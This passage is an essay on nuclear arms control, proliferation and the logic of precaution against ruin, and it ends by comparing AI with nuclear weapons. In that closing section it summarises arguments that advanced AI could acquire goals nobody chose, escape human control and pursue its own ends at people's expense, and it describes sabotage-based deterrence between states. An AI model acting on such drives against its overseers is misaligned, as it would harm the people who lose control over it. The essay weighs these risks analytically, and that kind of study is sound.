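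In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, although France and China kept testing in the atmosphere for years. It did much less to slow the arms race, because both superpowers moved their tests underground and carried out more of them after 1963 than before. It also didn't stop countries from getting a first bomb, since a bomb could work without a full test of its design, as the one dropped on Hiroshima had.

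The partial ban fell between the two futures that Snow presented in 1960. No bomb went off by accident or in war within his ten years. This suggests that the choice he presented was too stark, but it does not suggest that the treaty prevented an explosion.

### Kennedy's forecast and the nine nuclear states

At a press conference in March 1963, Kennedy said he was "haunted" by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He also said a future president might face a world with as many as 25. He was arguing for a test ban at the time and, like Snow, made his warning conditional, saying he feared this "unless we are successful" in the negotiations.

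There were seven nuclear-armed states in 1975, counting India, which exploded a device in 1974, and Israel, which has never confirmed its weapons. Today there are nine, which Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) lists as Russia, the United States, France, the United Kingdom, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

The difference between nine nuclear powers and 25 matters because danger arises between pairs of states. Nine powers form 36 pairs and 25 form 300, by the formula n(n − 1)/2. Most pairs would never be enemies, but even a small share of 300 would have meant many more chances for a crisis.

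Many people credit the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, with limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. Members without nuclear weapons accept inspections of their nuclear material and promise not to acquire weapons. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promise to negotiate toward disarmament. Almost every country joined, but India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

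The International Atomic Energy Agency, which governments set up in 1957, carries out the inspections. The historian Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, notes that several leading figures of the early nuclear age doubted that anyone could stop the bomb from spreading. Building the first international nuclear authority took over a decade. In her account, governments adopted the instruments they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones. Eisenhower's 1953 proposal for the agency was partly an attempt to make nuclear technology respectable and draw attention away from its military uses. The treaty regime was therefore a compromise from the start, far weaker than the authority Baruch had wanted.

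Mueller answers that the bomb spread slowly because few states wanted it. He writes that dozens of technically advanced countries considered it and nearly all decided that it was difficult, expensive and provocative. On this view, most of the treaty's members would have gone without the bomb anyway. Its long list of members is then weak evidence that it slowed the bomb's spread, since a country with no interest in the bomb loses little by joining.

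But the difficulty and expense that Mueller cites come partly from precaution. Countries that make nuclear equipment restrict its export, inspectors make a weapons programme harder to hide, and a government that is caught can lose its allies and trade. Without those controls, more states might have judged the bomb worth building.

Some governments clearly wanted the bomb. South Korea began a weapons programme in the early 1970s and dropped its plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium after the United States threatened its alliance and its loans. Taiwan gave way to American pressure in the 1970s and again in 1988, after a senior scientist in its programme had defected. In both cases, identifiable pressure changed what the government did, but it came from an ally, so the cases are better evidence that American policy worked than that the treaty did. Sweden's decision to drop its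 plans in the 1960s fits Mueller's account better, because Swedish politicians had come to doubt that the bomb was worth having.

Statistical work suggests that the treaty had some effect of its own. In a 2016 article, *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu found that members were less likely to pursue the bomb, even after accounting for uninterested states being more willing to join. That correction depends on measuring governments' interest in the bomb, which they often hide. Mueller is probably right that Kennedy's figure of 25 nuclear states was never likely, but South Korea and Taiwan make it hard to believe that the number would have stopped at nine without any effort to limit it.

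The treaty is under strain. Its review conference ended in May 2026 without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never develop nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites, which were under international inspection. Many other states were concerned that Iran had broken its inspection agreement. Attacks on nuclear sites may delay a bomb, but they also give a government reason to want one and to keep inspectors out.

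### Limits on arsenals, and their end

The first agreement on strategic arms, in 1972, froze the number of missile launchers but not of warheads. Both sides then put several warheads on each missile, and the arsenals kept growing. In 1985 President Reagan and Gorbachev declared that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* credits this declaration with helping to make two treaties possible. The INF Treaty of 1987 eliminated a category of missiles that included the Pershing II, which Soviet commanders had feared in 1983. START I, signed in 1991, required large cuts in strategic arms.

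Fear was only part of the reason for the cuts. The Cold War was also ending, and in the autumn of 1991 both sides withdrew thousands of short-range weapons through parallel announcements, without a treaty. Unlike the announcements, treaties let inspectors count missiles on the other side's bases. With fewer warheads, a war would burn fewer cities. In the formula p = w × q, cuts therefore mainly reduce q, the chance that a war would be ruinous, even if w, the chance of war, stays the same.

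New START, signed in 2010, was the last of these agreements. VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm* gives the treaty's limits as 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 delivery vehicles on each side, with on-site inspection. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to observe the warhead limits for another year if the United States did the same. Kommersant writes that the United States was not interested because it did not want to limit itself while China was building up its arsenal.

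Accounts differ on whether any informal understanding remained after New START ended. In the arms control podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Kommersant says that none did, and that Moscow and Washington were left without treaties, understandings or negotiations on new limits for the first time since the 1970s. Even if there was a handshake deal, it gave neither side a way to verify the other's compliance.

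A new agreement has to satisfy more countries than the old one did. The United States wants China to take part, and Russia wants the British and French arsenals included. France said in 2026 that it would enlarge its arsenal and stop publishing its size. China has about 600 warheads, while Russia and the United States have more than 5,000 each. China has long insisted that those two countries make deep cuts first.

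Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, in the first summit of their three countries. They repeated the 1985 wording and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) found no steps toward limits in their joint statement. Trump said that China had offered to stop building if the United States would cut 2,000 weapons, which he called "a hard thing". Xi's published remarks left out China's usual demand that the others cut first. One omission is weak evidence of a new policy, especially since Kang, in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, reports that China still makes the demand.

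More modest steps may be easier. Kang also reports that Xi proposed a crisis-communication mechanism for the three powers, which would extend the idea of the 1963 hotline. American and Chinese officials have informally discussed visits to each other's nuclear laboratories. One source in Scripps News' *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* said the idea came from the Chinese side.

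Testing has become another source of mistrust. In the autumn of 2025 Trump ordered his officials to test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, noted that nobody could tell whether he meant nuclear explosions or missile flights, even after statements from senior officials. Early in 2026 the United States accused China of a secret test in June 2020. Thanh Niên's *Mỹ thử nghiệm nổ ngầm dưới lòng đất với mục đích gì?* reports that China called the charge baseless and a pretext for American tests. The alleged method was decoupling, which muffles an explosion to make it harder for seismic stations to detect.

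Christopher Yeaw, the American official responsible for arms control, has used the suspected Chinese tests to justify preparations for explosive testing, according to Defense Daily's *Yeaw Ties Nuclear Testing Concerns To Arms Control, Modernization*. In *Experts*, Losey (2025) reports experts' warnings that if the United States resumed testing, other countries would follow and use the chance to catch up. The United States has conducted more than 1,000 nuclear tests and China fewer than 50, so China would probably learn more from a new round. A better answer to a suspected secret test is to improve detection. On 30 September 2026, the American nuclear weapons agency set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to help do this, and stressed that the experiment was not nuclear (NNSA, 2026).

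### Cheap precautions and exchanged dangers

The hotline, the 1971 agreement and better test detection cost little and take away almost nothing a cautious government would want to keep. The same is true of the switches and insensitive explosives that make an accidental detonation less likely. These measures are worth having even if Mueller is right that the danger was always small. They also require little trust in the other side, which helps explain why some have outlasted every limit on American and Russian arsenals.

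Other precautions reduced one danger but increased another. Launch on warning protects missiles from a surprise attack but makes a false alarm more dangerous. American guarantees to West Germany, Japan and South Korea gave those countries less reason to build their own bombs, but also meant that a local war could draw in a superpower. Even deep cuts in arsenals can increase the risk of attack if they leave a force so small that an enemy might hope to destroy it in one blow. Whether such a policy is a precaution depends on which danger is larger, and we cannot determine that from the fear of ruin alone.

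Governments went on building warheads by the tens of thousands despite warnings about the end of the world, so fear did not paralyse them, at least in weapons policy. It did misdirect them at times. Mueller's description of the great Cold War mistake, "to infer desperate intent from apparent capacity", fits the calls for preventive war, whose advocates assumed that a Soviet Union with the bomb would have to be fought. The Iraq war rested on the opposite error, imagining a capacity that no longer existed. In both cases people fixed on a particular enemy and saw attack as the remedy.

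Fear helped most when both sides feared the same accident. Kennedy and Khrushchev agreed to the hotline and the test ban within ten months of the Cuban crisis, and neither had to concede that the other was trustworthy. The Baruch Plan would have required far more, and it was proposed when Stalin feared nuclear war less than he feared the United States alone having the bomb.

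## Whether the nuclear case answers the objection that ruin arguments prove too much

Anyone who had applied the ruin argument strictly to past inventions would have rejected vaccines and antibiotics along with the hydrogen bomb, because no inventor could have proved any of them perfectly safe. Some critics conclude that the reasoning itself must be faulty, because it always justifies absurd precautions. Others conclude only that arguments from ruin usually mislead, so people should be doubtful when they hear a new one.

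The nuclear case can refute the claim that warnings of ruin are always mistaken, because a single sound warning is enough to do so, but it is compatible with the claim that they are usually mistaken. If 19 of 20 past warnings were mistaken and the warning about nuclear weapons was the only sound one, the record would still be poor.

But a poor record is less reassuring than it sounds. On those invented figures, a new warning has a 5% chance of being sound. If a sound warning means a 10% chance of ruin, the overall chance of ruin is 0.5%, which is far too high to ignore. Such a record is also hard to compile, because many famous false alarms were not about ruin. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), for example, the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, a catastrophe from which the world could have recovered.

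### An infinite loss

A strict version of the ruin argument shows most clearly how it could prove too much. Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about rare events, the philosopher Rupert Read and colleagues presented it in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014). They measured harm by the amount of destruction and how long it lasts. Ruin lasts forever, they reasoned, so its harm is infinite, and so is the expected loss (the probability of ruin multiplied by the harm) for any probability above zero. They concluded that no gain could outweigh this loss and that cost-benefit analysis was no longer useful.

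If ruin counts as an infinite loss, a one-in-a-trillion chance of it justifies any sacrifice to prevent it, just as a one-in-ten chance does, which is what the critics object to. Dangers also can't be ranked by expected loss. A policy that leaves a 10% chance of ruin and one that leaves a 0.001% chance both have an infinite expected loss, so the calculation gives no reason to prefer the safer one.

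Taleb and colleagues also assume that gains are always finite. But if a harm counts as infinite because it is permanent, so should a permanent benefit, or a technology that prevents some other kind of ruin. Blaise Pascal's argument for believing in God has the same weakness. As *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* points out, many religions promise eternal bliss to their own followers and eternal punishment to everyone else. The stakes are then infinite on several sides and don't favour any one religion.

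Taleb and colleagues don't fully follow their own rule. They treat some risks as practically zero because the earth has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years, and they don't worry about a probability of 10⁻³⁰. That is sensible, but 10⁻³⁰ times an infinite harm is still infinite, so they can ignore such a risk only if its probability matters.

### A finite loss

Suppose instead that ruin is an enormous but finite loss, L. Let p be the probability of ruin over the period that a precaution covers, r the fraction of that risk it removes, and C its full cost. The precaution is worth taking when

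p × r × L > C

For example, suppose L is the deaths of all 8 billion people alive, with each life valued at $1 million for illustration. A precaution costs $10 billion a year and removes a tenth of the risk. The table applies this precaution to two equally bad dangers that differ in likelihood.

| | More likely danger | Less likely danger |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of ruin (p) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a trillion |
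| Lives saved per year, on average | 800,000 | 0.0008 |
| Value of those lives | $800 billion | $800 |
| Cost of the precaution (C) | $10 billion | $10 billion |

The precaution is worth 80 times its cost against the more likely danger and less than its cost against the other. If the loss were infinite, the precaution would have been compulsory against both dangers at any price. Treating the loss as finite also makes it harder to use ruin as an excuse for preventive war, because the war's advocates have to count the people it would kill.

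Some precautions create a risk of ruin themselves. If a precaution adds a new chance s of ruin, the condition becomes

p × r × L > C + s × L

When L is very large, C hardly matters, and the choice depends mainly on whether the precaution removes more risk than it adds.

Making L finite does not fully solve the problem, because people disagree about what to include in it. Someone who also counted all the people who might live in the far future could make L millions of times larger. If L were more than 12.5 million times as large, even the precaution against the one-in-a-trillion danger would be worth $10 billion. People get results like this one if they let large enough stakes outweigh any probability, however tiny. Beckstead and Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that people who refuse to do this have to be implausibly averse to risk in other choices, and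 that their decisions can depend on distant events they cannot affect.

We can decide what to do about nuclear weapons without resolving that paradox, because the yearly chance of nuclear war is probably between 0.1% and 1%. *Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager* argues more generally that being allowed to ignore tiny probabilities doesn't justify ignoring substantial ones.

### Risks on every side

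Another objection is that precaution gives no guidance. *The Paralyzing Principle*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002), made this case against the strong form of the precautionary principle. That form requires governments to regulate whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. Sunstein did not object to weaker forms, such as the one governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, which says only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

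Sunstein objected to the strong form because regulation carries risks too. For example, stricter tests of new drugs protect patients from unsafe ones but delay those that would have saved lives. A ban on one hazard can push people toward another, as when a country that bans nuclear power burns more coal. The cost of regulation can also lead to deaths by making people poorer, since poorer people tend to be less healthy.

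Sunstein illustrated this with arsenic in American drinking water. Lowering the limit from 50 to 10 parts per billion would cost over $200 million a year. It might save more than 100 lives a year, or as few as six. But by one estimate, every $7 million that a regulation costs leads to one death through lower incomes, so the rule might also cause about 30 deaths. An official who had to avoid every possible harm could neither adopt the stricter limit nor keep the old one. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), Sunstein concluded that the principle "leads in no direction at all". He thought people find it useful only because they consider just a few of the risks.

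This is a good objection to any rule that treats every possible harm as decisive, and it applies to nuclear weapons too. Keeping them risks a war, and giving them up risks an attack or conquest. But the objection does not rule out comparing risks. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), Sunstein went on to argue that precautions against worst-case scenarios make sense when a catastrophe is possible, partly because people fail to appreciate how much a catastrophic loss matters.

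*Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) recommends that regulators facing irreversible harms they do not yet understand pay for an "option", a measure that would let them prevent the harm later if it proves serious. Biologists had done something like this in 1974, when they called for a pause in certain gene-splicing experiments. The next year, at a meeting in Asilomar, California, they agreed to resume most of the experiments under containment, and American regulators relaxed the rules as the fears faded. The delay did little harm, and the biologists would have been glad of it if the danger had been real.

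Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein still called it "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, but attractive under certain conditions, including that the worst cases are very bad and "not improbable". That condition is close to the inequality above, since both consider the size of a loss and its probability. The condition is less useful when nobody can estimate the probability. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), written after Sunstein had worked on the problem for many years, ends with what he called a "mildly desperate" request for help from decision theorists.

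### Restricting precaution to ruin

Taleb and colleagues answer the charge of paralysis by applying the principle only to harm that can spread through a whole system and could end in total, irreversible ruin. For everything else, they recommend weighing costs and benefits as usual. A pedestrian who misjudges the traffic, for example, may die, but the mistake does not spread to everyone else. They argue that this version does not stop progress either, because inventors can keep making small mistakes and learning from them, so long as no mistake can destroy the whole system.

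They add that Sunstein fails to distinguish thin-tailed risks from fat-tailed ones. In a thin-tailed risk, no single event is large enough to dominate the total, just as no person weighs as much as ten average adults. In a fat-tailed risk, one event can outweigh all the others together, just as one person can be richer than the poorest two billion combined. Years of experience are a good guide to the future of a thin-tailed risk but can be badly misleading about a fat-tailed one, because the event that matters most may not have happened yet.

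Restricting the principle answers Sunstein's objections about arsenic and drug testing, because the restricted principle doesn't cover those cases. It doesn't help when every option carries a systemic risk. Taleb and colleagues recommend removing the source of a danger rather than adding a new measure that may have its own dangers. That advice supports taking missiles off alert, but it doesn't settle how far a country can safely disarm while its rivals keep their weapons.

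They consider the risks of nuclear energy well studied and the harm from local use much smaller than from global use, so they recommend weighing costs and benefits for small amounts. For large amounts, they would worry about an unseen risk and apply the precautionary principle. They also worry about waste, some of which remains hazardous for hundreds of thousands of years. They say the threat must always remain local but do not specify how much nuclear energy is too much, which is the most important question for a country that wants to replace all its coal plants with reactors.

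Taleb and colleagues are much stricter about genetically modified crops, which they put under the principle because the plants can spread and crossbreed beyond anyone's control. They reject the reply that such crops might prevent hunger, comparing it to urging people to play Russian roulette to get out of poverty. But they do not describe how a modified maize plant could bring about the end of humanity. They show that its effects could be widespread, but not that they could be ruinous, and one could make the same case against plastics. Farmers have planted these crops on a large scale since 1996 without an ecological collapse. Taleb and colleagues are right that this does not prove the crops safe, but people need some positive reason to fear ruin. Even in its restricted form, the ruin argument proves too much when applied to these crops.

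### Reactors and coal

Civilian nuclear power uses the same chain reaction as the fission bomb, and people have feared both for some of the same reasons, especially radiation. But most power reactors run on uranium containing 3 to 5% of the isotope that sustains the reaction, compared with about 90% in a typical uranium bomb. A reactor can melt, burn or burst, but it can't explode like a nuclear weapon.

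The worst accident so far, at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986, did terrible but limited harm. It killed about 30 people within a few months and forced some 350,000 to leave their homes. A group of UN agencies estimated in 2005 that the radiation might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed to it.

Coal kills far more people than nuclear power for the same amount of electricity. Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data estimates that coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, roughly the electricity 150,000 Europeans use in a year. Most of those deaths are from air pollution. Her estimate for nuclear power is 0.03, which includes deaths from Chernobyl and the 2011 Fukushima accident, but estimates of the Chernobyl deaths vary widely. If the true number were 60,000, near the top of the range critics of nuclear power have proposed, the nuclear rate would rise to about 0.6,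 still about a fortieth of the rate for coal.

Opposition to nuclear power has therefore caused deaths wherever coal took its place. The climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution since 1971. After Fukushima, Germany decided to close all its reactors. Stephen Jarvis and two other economists estimated in 2019 that the closures caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), by Matthew Neidell and two colleagues, found that Japan's shutdown of its reactors raised electricity prices, so people heated their homes less and more of them died in cold weather. By their estimate, these deaths outnumbered those from the accident.

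It is harder to say how much of nuclear power's decline is due to its opponents. American utilities cancelled more than 100 reactor orders, many of them before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. After the 1973 oil crisis, electricity demand grew more slowly than the utilities had expected, and high interest rates made large plants expensive to finance. Protest and regulation added delays and costs, but even without them many of those reactors would probably not have been built.

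One of the opponents' fears was not bounded in the same way. Nuclear power can help countries acquire the materials and skills for a bomb, which can raise the chance of nuclear war. The world's reactors produce about 2,700 terawatt-hours a year. If coal would otherwise supply all of that, they save about 66,000 lives a year. If nuclear power also raised the yearly chance of a war that killed 500 million people by just over 0.01 percentage points, the expected deaths would cancel this benefit.

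So the comparison with coal does not by itself answer someone who opposes exporting reactors to a country that might want a bomb. It is a much better answer to someone who wants to close plants in a country that already has nuclear weapons, or in one like Germany that is not seeking them. Most of the world's nuclear electricity comes from countries that have nuclear weapons.

### Aaronson and Alexander

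Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on AI safety at OpenAI, used this history in *Should GPT exist?* (2023) to caution against alarm about AI. He recalled that the anti-nuclear campaigners of the 1970s and 1980s were certain they were saving the world. In his view, they drove up the cost of nuclear power, made the world more dependent on fossil fuels and helped cause the climate crisis. He concluded that nobody should be confident in a detailed forecast of AI's future, whether hopeful or disastrous.

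Aaronson did not argue that all fears of technology are foolish, and he treated nuclear weapons as a separate case that governments were right to restrict. He also wrote that nuclear explosives had never found a civilian use, but the Soviet Union used more than 100 for purposes such as digging reservoirs and putting out gas fires. He would accept a risk of existential catastrophe as high as 2% in return for answers to humanity's greatest questions. With 8 billion people alive, a 2% chance of killing everyone amounts to 160 million deaths on average. Many people would refuse that trade, but anyone who considers it is treating the loss as finite.

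Scott Alexander, an essayist who often writes about AI risk, answered in *Kelly Bets on Civilization* (2023). He agreed with Aaronson about nuclear power and thought that society often does great harm by being too careful. But he argued that technology's good record in general should not outweigh specific knowledge about one project. If a terrorist were setting up a laboratory to make a supervirus, nobody would accept that past fears of science had usually proved exaggerated as a reason to let him continue.

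His main argument came from gambling. Suppose a gambler starts with $1,000 and can bet any amount on each toss of a coin. Each bet has a 75% chance of doubling the stake and a 25% chance of losing it. Betting everything every time gives the highest average return. After five tosses the average is about $7,600, but the gambler has a 76% chance of having lost everything, and after 50 tosses ruin is almost certain.

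The Kelly criterion, named after the physicist John Kelly, tells the gambler how much to bet for the fastest growth in the long run. If f is the fraction of the money at stake on each toss, the long-run growth rate is

0.75 × ln(1 + f) + 0.25 × ln(1 − f)

This is highest when f is one half. A gambler who bets half each time would typically have nearly $700,000 after 50 tosses. Alexander concluded that science and technology are excellent bets, so people should take many of them but not stake everything on one. Developing a technology that could destroy the world would stake everything, whereas developing nuclear power at full speed might, by his reckoning, have caused one or two more accidents like Chernobyl, from which society would have recovered.

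The analogy shows why harm that people can recover from should be treated differently from harm they can't. But it has the same flaw as the infinite loss. As f, the fraction bet, approaches 1, the logarithm of what remains after losing falls without limit, so the formula always rules out betting everything, even with a 99.9999% chance of winning. Alexander recognized this problem. He noted that the first vaccination also carried some minute chance of a pathogen that killed everyone, and he did not think people should never take such risks. His case therefore depends on the chance of ruin being large enough to matter, which the Kelly criterion cannot show.

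### What makes a fear of ruin credible

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes two attempts by philosophers who defend precaution to separate serious threats from fanciful ones. Stephen Gardiner accepts maximin only where people cannot estimate the probabilities, care little about gains beyond a guaranteed minimum, would risk unacceptable outcomes by choosing otherwise, and face "realistic" threats. David Resnik requires threats to be plausible but not probable, and he counts a threat as plausible if scientific arguments support it, such as a precedent or a close analogy. Both tests exclude pure fantasy but leave much to judgment.

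The fear of nuclear weapons has more specific support than most fears about technology. States have set off more than 2,000 nuclear explosions, so the mechanism of destruction is beyond doubt. Analysts can estimate how many warheads exist and how powerful they are. Official records document false warnings, accidents and commanders who misread events. Several research groups have separately modelled the effects on climate and agree that enough soot in the stratosphere would cool the planet.

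Reactors also have well-documented accidents and a known mechanism of harm, but the evidence on scale shows that the harm is limited. A danger can therefore be well documented without being a danger of ruin. For modified crops, by contrast, nobody has identified a mechanism that would lead to ruin.

A fear from the bomb project also failed the test. In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that a fission bomb might ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere and burn the whole planet. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, soon judged this practically impossible. In *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946), Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller calculated that the burning air would lose energy faster than it gained it, so the reaction would die out. They still recommended more work because the argument was complex and the experimental data were poor.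 Igniting the atmosphere would have caused at least as great a loss as a nuclear war. If physicists had treated that loss as infinite, only a calculation that brought the probability to exactly zero could have reassured them.

These criteria are less useful early on, when a warning would help most. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, recalls that Admiral William Leahy, the senior American military officer at the end of the Second World War, called the atomic bomb a foolish project and predicted, "The bomb will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives." Leahy had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy. His experience was with chemical explosives, and it seemed absurd that two inert lumps of metal could destroy a city.

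Nielsen also imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and a surface covered in magnesium dust. Its inhabitants might never have seen a fire, since carbon dioxide puts out most flames. But burning magnesium can take oxygen from carbon dioxide, so a hot enough spark could set the whole surface alight. The inhabitants would find the danger ridiculous until they understood the chemistry, and by then they could easily start the fire.

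Much of the support for the nuclear fear also came late. In 1955 governments kept most weapons accidents secret and nobody had proposed nuclear winter, so a strict sceptic could have dismissed the danger of ruin for lack of evidence. It is therefore better to use the criteria to raise or lower p than to require a warning to meet them before anyone acts on it. A new danger with a plausible mechanism but few recorded failures can still justify cheap precautions and more research. *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values* (2005) similarly argues for expected values over "better safe than sorry", but concludes that they still justify a high degree of caution with novel and transformative technologies.

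### Two rejoinders

A precaution can be justified even if the disaster never happens, so the absence of a nuclear war doesn't show that nuclear weapons were one more false alarm, as a sceptic might claim. Gardiner's everyday example of justified precaution is insurance, and a homeowner whose house never burns down was not wrong to buy it. Precautions against nuclear war were justified if the chance of war was high enough at the time, and even 0.1% a year would have been.

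Taleb and colleagues go too far in the other direction when they reject any argument from the fact that ruin has not happened yet. The long peace counts against people who thought war almost certain within a few decades, and a sceptic can fairly cite their forecasts as examples of how warnings of ruin usually go wrong.

The other reply is that nuclear war might not have been ruin in the strict sense, because the survivors might have rebuilt. This reply is better, and it means the nuclear case is only a possible example of strict ruin.

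But precaution was worthwhile even if recovery was certain. Suppose the yearly chance of general war was 0.5% and such a war would have killed 1 billion people. A measure that removed 1% of that risk would have saved an average of 50,000 lives a year. If the yearly chance was 0.1%, it would have saved 10,000, which is still a great many for something as cheap as a teleprinter link.

This is enough to refute the claim that reasoning from a small chance of an enormous loss always leads to absurd precautions. It does not prove the stricter claim that no benefit could ever justify a risk of ruin. The case for the hotline did not depend on that stricter claim, because a modest probability of a billion deaths was enough to justify setting it up.

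## How AI resembles and differs from weapons built to destroy

In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. CISAC's *Today's AI Threat* quotes the statement and objects to equating AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack. The signatories did not quite do that, since they also listed pandemics, which spread more gradually. But their statement was too short to explain why AI might bring ruin.

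Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that if anyone builds AI more capable than humans, people will by default lose control of it, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). Engineers run a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, instead of writing it line by line. Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), an interview with Soares, therefore describes the result as "grown" rather than "crafted". Yudkowsky and Soares expect this process to give the system drives that nobody chose. If it could out-plan people, it might then pursue its own ends at their expense, and they would not get a second try. Soares therefore wants a binding international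 freeze on most advanced AI research, according to the host of a Carnegie Endowment podcast.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang start from the rivalry between states. Schmidt once ran Google, Wang founded the data company Scale AI, and Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In their view, a state that built it would threaten all the others, whether it kept control of the system or lost it. Rivals would therefore have reason to sabotage the project, by anything from a covert cyberattack to a strike on its data centres, and that prospect might deter anyone from trying to build it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which any attack would bring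 devastating retaliation.

Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, while sabotage of a rival's AI project has to come before the project is finished. Sabotage therefore resembles, in milder form, the preventive war that Russell once supported. Nuclear deterrence became more stable as both sides learned to hide and protect their missiles, but sabotage works only while the rival's data centres remain exposed. A government would also have to decide when a project had become dangerous enough to attack, without any signal as plain as a missile launch. To reduce these problems, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend clearly communicated steps of escalation, more openness about data centres, and sites far from cities.

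### Objections to the comparison

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) reject the nuclear model for three reasons. AI has uses in nearly every sector. It needs no ingredient that governments can withhold as they withhold plutonium. Its strategic value rises gradually with performance, whereas even a crude bomb transforms a country's position. Horowitz and Kahn prefer to rely on technical standards and existing bodies, such as those that regulate medicines and aviation. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) also recommends norms of responsible behaviour over attempts to lock down development.

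The Pentagon declared the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company would not drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The writer Ben Thompson had argued that if a private company had developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the American military, the government would have had every incentive to destroy it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who objected to the Pentagon's decision, replies in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026) that a nuclear bomb "does one thing", while AI is closer to industrialization, a general-purpose technology with uses across the whole economy. When industry made aerial bombing and chemical weapons possible, free societies restricted those uses but did not seize every factory. Patel wants governments to treat AI the same way.

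The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also compare AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect its effects to unfold over decades, because organizations adopt new methods slowly, and they think people can keep control of it. They would put more effort into making society resilient to misuse than into limiting who has the technology. For example, the same request for a persuasive email could come from a marketer or a fraudster, so email filters may offer better protection than restrictions on the model. Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt forecasts of sudden economic change, but it is less reassuring about loss of control, because a sufficiently capable system might do great harm from a few data centres before most companies had adopted it.

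These critics show that AI is not much like a weapon. But it could still ruin civilization, and its differences from a weapon might make it harder to control.

### What the bomb was for

Nuclear weapons were designed to destroy cities, so nobody had to argue that they could. People build AI systems to write software, answer questions and speed up research. If these systems threaten civilization, the threat is a by-product of that work or comes from people misusing the systems.

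One inference from this difference is that warnings about AI need more evidence. Most useful products never come close to ending civilization, so anyone who says that a particular one might has to explain how. This demand is fair, and it matches the criteria for a credible fear of ruin, which include a plausible mechanism.

But the bomb's purpose established only that one weapon could destroy one city, while the fear was about the end of civilization. Fallout was mostly a side effect, and so was the smoke that might cause a nuclear winter and starve neutral countries. Nobody intended for a faulty chip to start a war, either. The evidence that nuclear weapons might cause ruin had to come from climate science and accident records, much as the evidence about AI has to come from research on how these systems behave.

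The designers could be wrong even about the effect they intended. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom's 2019 article on technologies that could devastate civilization, describes the 1954 American test Castle Bravo. Scientists had calculated that the new hydrogen bomb would yield about 6 megatons, and at most 8, because they assumed that only one of the two kinds of lithium in it would contribute to the reaction. The other kind contributed even more, and the yield was 15 megatons. Fallout poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

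Products with no destructive purpose have also done damage on a global scale, so a product's purpose is only weak evidence that its effects will be harmless. Manufacturers put CFC gases in refrigerators because CFCs were safer to handle than the toxic gases in earlier models. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light.

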